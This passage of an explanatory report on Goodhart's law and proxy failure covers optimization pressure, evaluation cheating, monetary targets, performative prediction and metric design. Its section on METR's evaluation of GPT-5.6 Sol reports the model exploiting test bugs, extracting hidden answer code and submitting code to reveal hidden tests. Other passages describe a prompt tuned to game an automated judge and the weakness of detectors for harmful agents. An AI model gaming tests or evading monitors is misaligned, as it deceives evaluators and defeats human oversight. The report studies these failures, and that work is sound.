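Proxy A would look much better than proxy B in an ordinary check, because its average error at the usual frequencies is 0.05, compared with 0.46 for B. But A's largest errors are on the two rarest outputs, while B's largest error is on the most common one.

Wahi compares three methods of optimization. The first, tilting, multiplies each frequency by e^(λ × score) and rescales, as an idealized form of training with a KL penalty. The second takes the best of n outputs. The third, limited steering, stands for rewriting a prompt. It can only shift probability along a fixed direction, from a towards e or back, and only so far. These are the average true values, starting from 0.31, at the best strength and at the greatest strength Wahi considers:

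| Method | Proxy A, best strength | Proxy A, greatest strength | Proxy B, greatest strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best of n | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Limited steering | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Whether proxy A is safe to optimize depends on the method. Limited steering nearly doubles the true value and stays close to its best result even at full strength. Taking the best of n does slightly better with eight outputs, but from 87 outputs on it does worse than not optimizing at all, and by 4,096 it almost always picks e.

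Limited steering isn't safer in general, because it also fails badly with proxy B. B's error is on an output that is already common, so a little steering is enough to exploit it. Wahi gives another example with three equally common outputs, all worthless, one of which the proxy scores at 1. If the overrated output is the second, moving to frequencies of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 makes it less common, even though the divergence is 0.28. Raising its frequency to 0.40 takes a divergence of only about 0.013, but increases the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.40.

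Wahi chose the numbers to illustrate these possibilities, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. But he cites a case from a working system, in which an automated judge assessed the reasons a program gave for its findings. Changing the program's prompt to copy vocabulary the judge tended to pass raised the share of reasons that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but didn't change the program's precision in identifying defects.

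### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes optimization makes it unclear what a score means. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate work containing code to reveal the hidden tests.

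METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored this cheating:

| Scoring of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, and long tasks are the most informative about a capable model. That is why the upper end of the interval corresponds to more than five years of full-time work.

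Limited task coverage is a problem as well as cheating, because METR considers 270 hours far outside the range in which its tasks give reliable measurements. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might get different figures from the same model. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

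Testers can detect some kinds of cheating. Wahi describes a test item whose official answer is deliberately wrong, so a system working honestly should fail it. A system that passes has probably seen the answer key. Such an item can't detect a system that cheats in some other way or only on other items.

### Finding the boundary in advance

One way to predict the peak is to measure the target at low pressure and extrapolate. In Gao's formula for the best of n, the gain divided by d falls linearly with d, so two measurements are enough in principle. Suppose the gain is 0.9 at d = 1 and 1.275 at d = 1.5. Then α is 1 and β is 0.1, so the peak is at d = 5, or about 200 billion answers. If the second measurement is 1.2 instead, about 6% lower, the predicted peak is at d = 2.75, or about 5,200 answers. Useful predictions therefore need many precise measurements of the target, and they apply only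 to the same proxy and method.

Without measurements of the target, one can look for unusual behaviour. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. They measured how often a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. The results ranged from 45% to 89% across five tasks, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one of them. An agent can behave unusually because it is better than the trusted one, and a harmful agent may differ from the trusted one in only a few actions.

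A more cautious method, based on the coverage inequality, is to increase the selection pressure in steps and check the winning options at each step. The best of 200 answers is the better of two winners, each the best of 100. No answer is therefore more than twice as likely to win among 200 as among 100, so the average error at most doubles. If the winners among 100 have an average error of 0.05, the average among 200 is at most 0.10. Checking the winners among 200 can show whether the error has grown that much before anyone doubles the number again.

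This bound applies to the true average error, which a small sample can underestimate. The method also needs each step to be small, and replacing an agent with a more capable one may be a large step. If a small network almost never leaves a car standing on the ramp and a larger one always does, the ratio between their distributions is very large, and checking the small network provides almost no evidence about the larger one.

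## When using the proxy changes what it measures

The coverage bounds in the previous section assume that the proxy's error on each option is fixed, so that selection only changes which options come up. But acting on a proxy can also change the errors. A forecast that a bank will fail may be accurate while it is private but wrong once depositors have read it. Checking more cases beforehand doesn't help, because the relationship people checked no longer holds.

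### Goodhart's monetary targets

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Several measures of money had moved closely with national income and prices. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of an unsigned first-person account that is evidently Goodhart's own, describes how each country tended to choose the measure whose relationship with incomes had been most stable, and how many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The breakdown seemed worst for the chosen measures.

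Economists at the Bank of England had estimated equations for how much money people and companies would want to hold. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (Hacche, 1974) built on an earlier paper that had judged such equations accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". In 1971 the authorities introduced a reform called competition and credit control, which ended the ceilings on bank lending and, according to the Bank of England's *Does the money supply really matter*, gave interest rates a greater role. The equations for narrow money (M1, mainly cash and current accounts) still worked in most quarters, but broad money (M3, which adds savings deposits) grew persistently faster than the equations predicted. Hacche attributes the failure to changes in the banks' behaviour. The old equations described how customers behaved when banks had little freedom to compete for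 deposits, and the reform gave banks that freedom.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart joked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. He later told the interviewer for Radix UK's *Big data* that he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for his serious articles.

The evidence behind the remark was limited, as he admits in his account. An oil shock and a property boom had disturbed many economic relationships in 1973 and 1974. The optimizer's curse may also have contributed, since when a measure is chosen for its good record, some of that record is probably luck. But luck alone wouldn't make the chosen measure less reliable than the ones nobody chose.

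The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. For example, he thought achievement tests were useful when teachers aimed at general competence, but became less informative and made teaching worse when teachers aimed at the scores.

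The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people adapt to the policy they expect, so an equation estimated under one policy can't predict the effects of another. Suppose unemployment has always fallen when inflation was unexpectedly high, because employers mistook rising prices for rising demand. If a government then keeps inflation high to create jobs, employers will soon expect it and no longer hire more people. Goodhart considers his own law somewhat more general because officials respond to targets too, and may overlook manipulation so they can claim success.

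### Correlated but not a cause

A proxy can fail in this way even if nobody tries to defeat it. Suppose half the pupils in a school read at home. Of those who do, 90% pass a vocabulary test and 80% can understand an unfamiliar text. Of the others, 20% pass and 30% can understand the text. Among pupils with the same reading habits, those who pass the test are as likely to understand the text as those who fail.

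In the school's records, 71% of the pupils who pass can understand the text, compared with 36% of those who fail. The head teacher therefore has every pupil memorize the word list, and they all pass, but the share who understand the text stays at 55%. The 71% was the correct probability of understanding for a pupil *observed* to pass, but the head teacher needed the probability for a pupil *made* to pass.

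Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where an intervention can go wrong. Memorizing the list is an example of what they call metric manipulation, and so is a teacher changing the grades. Another mistake is to intervene between the target and the measure. An infection causes a fever, which raises the reading on a thermometer, so a drug that lowers the fever lowers the reading without curing the infection.

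The remaining possibility is to intervene on a cause that the proxy and the target share. If the head gets every pupil to read at home, 90% pass the test and the share who understand the text rises from 55% to 80%. But the test no longer helps to identify who understands, because the correlation came entirely from differences in home reading. A successful policy can therefore remove the correlation between a proxy and its target.

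### Responses from people with other goals

In other cases, a proxy stops tracking its goal because people respond to it in their own interest. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) begins with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid residents for dead rats. The bodies piled up, so the officials began to pay for tails instead, at one cent each. Residents delivered thousands. Then people noticed tailless rats running through the city, and some residents began to breed rats. When the programme ended, the breeders released their stock and the rat population surged.

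Before the bounty, nobody had a reason to breed rats, so a tail was good evidence of a dead wild one. The measure failed because the bounty gave people a reason to breed them. Suppose, with invented costs, that hunting a rat takes 0.6 cents' worth of labour and breeding one takes 0.2 cents' worth. At one cent a tail, a hunter makes 0.4 cents per rat and a breeder makes 0.8. If three quarters of the tails come from bred rats, a thousand tails mean only 250 fewer wild rats.

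John and colleagues report the common view that higher stakes put more pressure on a proxy. In this example, though, cutting the bounty to half a cent would make things worse, because hunters would lose money while breeders would still profit. Lower stakes help if cheating has a large fixed cost, such as the cost of building cages.

People can also exploit a proxy without faking anything. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent who chooses which options to present, knowing how someone else will select among them. Suppose a client tends to approve projects that come with long reports. A consultant could write long reports on the projects that pay her most and short reports on the rest. The client would then tend to approve the projects that pay her most, even though every report is honest.

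The two mechanisms call for different responses. The head teacher could have avoided the mistake by learning why pupils pass the test. But even if the officials in Hanoi had understood rats perfectly, residents could still have defeated the scheme by finding an easier way to get tails.

### Forecasts that change the event

Probability estimates can fail by the same two mechanisms. Suppose doctors have always sent patients with a certain condition to intensive care, where 5% of them die. Without intensive care, 20% would die. A program trained on the hospital's records correctly forecasts a risk of 5%. If the hospital uses this forecast to decide who can safely go home, the risk for the patients it sends home rises to 20%. In the adversarial case, a pattern of spending may predict fraud until a bank starts blocking it and thieves change how they spend.

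In 2020 Juan Perdomo and his co-authors gave a general account of such cases under the name *performative prediction*, in which a prediction influences the outcome it is about. Suppose the probability that a bank fails is

0.1 + 0.5f

where f is the published forecast. Even if everyone expects the bank to survive, it has a 10% chance of failing. A published forecast of 0.1 leads some depositors to withdraw their money, which raises the probability to 0.15. If the forecaster corrects the forecast to 0.15, the probability becomes 0.175, and then 0.1875. Each correction halves the remaining distance to 0.2, where the forecast is *self-consistent*, meaning that publishing it makes it true.

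Whether repeated correction converges depends on how people respond to the forecasts. In each row of the table, the forecaster first publishes 0.1, then always publishes the probability that resulted from the previous forecast.

| Probability of the event | Results of the first three forecasts | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.5f | 0.15, 0.175, 0.188 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 + 0.8f | 0.18, 0.244, 0.295 | 0.5 |
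| 0.3 − 0.5f | 0.25, 0.175, 0.213 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 − f | 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.3 |

The last two rows describe warnings that make the event less likely, such as an epidemic forecast that persuades people to stay at home. In the last row, the forecasts alternate between 0.1 and 0.5 forever. A forecaster who knew the formula could publish 0.3 immediately, but one who only corrects past errors would never reach it.

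Perdomo and his co-authors proved that retraining a model on the outcomes it produces converges if the model's influence is small enough. In these examples, that means when the forecast changes, the probability must change by less. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that retraining can converge even when the influence is strong, if the outcomes also contain a small signal that doesn't depend on the model and the retraining procedure suitably normalizes or regularizes the predictions. Suppose each round of outcomes equals twice the last predictions plus a weak fixed signal. Without rescaling, the predictions would grow without limit. If the procedure rescales them to the same overall size after every round, the signal still adds to the predictions in the same direction each time, so they gradually line up with it.

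### Self-consistent and still a bad choice

A self-consistent forecast does not always have the best consequences. In the first row of the table, publishing 0.2 gives the bank a 20% chance of failing, while publishing 0 would give it only a 10% chance. A regulator who wants to protect depositors would prefer to publish 0, even though that forecast is false. In the third row, a warning of 0.6 would prevent the event, so the forecast would turn out to be badly wrong.

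The self-consistent forecast may not even be the most accurate one. Suppose we score a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting the event as 1 and its absence as 0. In the second row, the average error is

0.1 + 0.6f − 0.6f²

The self-consistent forecast of 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, the highest possible for a self-consistent forecast. Publishing either 0 or 1 has an average squared error of only 0.1, because either forecast makes the outcome easier to predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that a predictor can be fully calibrated to the outcomes it produces and still have the largest possible loss on them.

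Asking a forecaster for the true probability isn't enough, because that probability depends on which forecast is published. A decision-maker can choose the forecast whose results have the highest expected utility. However, this is an argument for exaggeration, which affects how people respond next time. If residents learn that the health department says 0.6 when it believes 0.2, they will discount its warnings, and the formula that justified the exaggeration will no longer hold. But people who check the self-consistent forecast against the record will find no reason to stop believing it.

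### Value capture

Using a metric can change what people value. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. People enter a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of their values, and come to care about that version instead. A commenter on the essay *goodhart as epistemologist* explains Nguyen's view with school grades. Detailed accounts of pupils' work are hard to compare across schools, but grades can be used by other institutions, and officials can add them up and act on them. People then start to care about grades instead of learning, and not only because they are gaming the system.

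Suppose a student can take a course that will give her 9 units of understanding and a grade of 75, or one that will give her 4 units and a grade of 90. If she values understanding but needs the grade for a job, she may take the second course and be sorry about what she missed. If she has come to value only the grade, she will take it without any sense of loss. Her regret, as this report defines it, is then 5 by her old values but zero by her new ones, so asking whether she is satisfied won't reveal a problem.

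Accounting researchers call a related mistake *surrogation*, in which managers come to believe that a measure captures performance better than it does. Evidence can correct that belief, but it is harder to correct someone who knows that grades are a poor measure of learning and no longer cares. Value capture also undermines Neth's advice to pursue a proxy and stop when things get worse, because it can leave the person unable to see that things are getting worse.

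A change of this kind can be good, as when someone starts running to reach a daily step count and comes to love running. The objection to value capture therefore needs some standard besides the person's present preferences, such as what the student would endorse if she remembered why she first wanted the grade. People who doubt that there is one true utility function will find that standard hard to apply in some cases, though the student's case seems fairly clear.

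### Whether every goal-directed system is at risk

John and colleagues argue that rat bounties, exam scores, drug addiction and peacocks' tails all involve the same process, which they call *proxy failure*. In their terms, a regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. They propose that pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal equally well.

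A proxy can fail this way without anyone cheating. In one account of addiction, the brain uses dopamine signals as a proxy for the value of actions. Addictive drugs raise the signal directly, so the brain overvalues taking them. The "agents" here are patterns of neural activity that compete for influence but have no intentions.

Proxies don't always fail. Grades may inflate and still show which students did better. Some biological signals are impossible to fake because the quality they indicate directly causes them. Competition can also restrain whoever sets the proxy, since a firm that rewards the wrong thing for too long may go bankrupt. Failure may become more likely as systems become more complex, but nobody has rigorously tested that claim.

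Several commentators on the article objected to how it assigns goals. Nonacs denied that peacocks' showy tails are a failure. If other peahens prefer such tails, a peahen who chooses a showy mate will have attractive sons, and so more descendants. Pernu argued that addiction is a success for the dopamine system, and suggested replacing talk of goals and agents with the terms of control theory. Bartlett thought the article underrated goal-directed forces in evolution. Another commentator disputed the opening example, describing the rat count as one of a range of exploitative colonial practices rather than a faulty proxy.

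John and colleagues replied that whether something counts as proxy failure always depends on the choice of regulator, goal and agent, and that no single choice is correct. This reply answers the counterexamples but weakens the general claim, because anyone who can choose the goal afterwards can find a failure almost anywhere. The theory is more useful when somebody has stated the goal in advance, as the officials in Hanoi had. They could have used it to ask how many ways there were to get a tail without reducing the number of rats.

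### Why a thermostat doesn't spoil its measure

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized Goodhart's law in 1997 in the form "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *goodhart as epistemologist*, the writer Dan Davies objects that this is false of a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a room and acts to control it. The temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is controlling. The number of smallpox infections was likewise a good measure of progress towards eliminating the disease. Davies thinks Goodhart's law is about trying to control a hidden quantity through something that people believe is related to it. Central banks that target inflation itself don't have the problem Goodhart described.

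His advice is to target what one cares about. That explains much of the thermostat's success, but a thermostat responds to the temperature of its sensor. It works because the heating can warm the sensor only by warming the room. A lamp beside the sensor would keep the heating off and leave the room cold, and a tenant who wants more heat can cool the sensor with a damp cloth. The measure stays reliable if all the available ways of changing it work by changing the target, and if nobody with a different goal can manipulate it. An infection count meets the first condition but fails the second if local officials get into trouble for reporting cases.

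Successful control can hide a causal relationship. In a house with a good thermostat, fuel use rises and falls with the weather while the indoor temperature stays at 20 degrees, so fuel use and indoor temperature are uncorrelated. Someone who saw only those two records might conclude that burning fuel has no effect on temperature. Similarly, if a central bank used the money supply to keep prices perfectly steady, money and prices would be uncorrelated even though the policy relied on the link between them.

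### Random, multiple and causal metrics

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski recommends randomness against adversarial failure. It helps for the same reason as in games where a predictable player loses. Suppose a teacher has 100 hours to cover ten topics, and pupils' knowledge of a topic is the square root of the hours spent on it. If the teacher knows which topic the exam will cover, she can spend all 100 hours on it. Pupils then score 10, but their average knowledge of the ten topics is only 1. If the examiner draws the topic at random after the teaching ends, her best plan is to spend 10 hours on each topic. The score falls to about 3.2, and average knowledge rises to the same figure.

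This works because of diminishing returns. If knowledge rose in proportion to hours, every plan would have the same expected score, and the teacher could still gamble on one topic. A commenter on Demski's post raises the same objection to combining metrics. A system that gives equal weight to making paperclips and staples may make whichever is cheaper.

David Manheim defends both random and multiple metrics in that discussion. He argues that if people are unsure which of several measures causes the target, an action that serves the target will probably raise most of them, while a trick that raises one will usually not affect the others. He concedes that weighting can't fix a bad enough set of metrics. In the school example, adding a spelling test wouldn't help if pupils could memorize that list too, but adding a conversation about an unfamiliar book would, because the easiest way to do well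 in it is to become a better reader.

Manheim's practical standard is that cheating should cost more than serving the real goal. In the invented figures for Hanoi, breeding a rat was 0.4 cents cheaper than hunting one. If officials fined breeders 20 cents for each bred tail they detected, inspecting just over 2% of tails would make hunting more profitable, provided inspectors could tell a bred rat's tail from a wild one's. Random tests also have a drawback, since people want to know how others will judge them. One commentator on John and colleagues noted that students demand exact curricula and objective criteria, which also make it easier to study only for the test.

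The remaining proposal is to reward something that produces the target. In the example, the head teacher could reward reading at home instead of vocabulary scores, and understanding would rise to 80% if every pupil read at home. But pupils could falsify their reading logs or choose the easiest books, so a measure that normally causes the target can stop doing so once it is rewarded. The reward can also draw effort away from other causes, such as good lessons.

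Measuring the target itself avoids these problems but may give individuals little reason to act. As John and colleagues point out, even a perfect rat census wouldn't show which residents had helped, so each could leave the work to others. A city could use both measures by paying individuals for tails and continuing the bounty only while traps in each district catch fewer rats. Residents who wanted to keep selling tails might then interfere with the traps, so officials would have to place them secretly and move them often.

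Before relying on any such scheme, people can try it in randomly chosen places and compare the target there and elsewhere. This tests the effect of acting on the metric, which can't be measured from records that predate the policy. But the trial has to last long enough, and offer large enough rewards, for people to find ways to game the metric. In Hanoi, deliveries of dead rats rose rapidly for the first few months.
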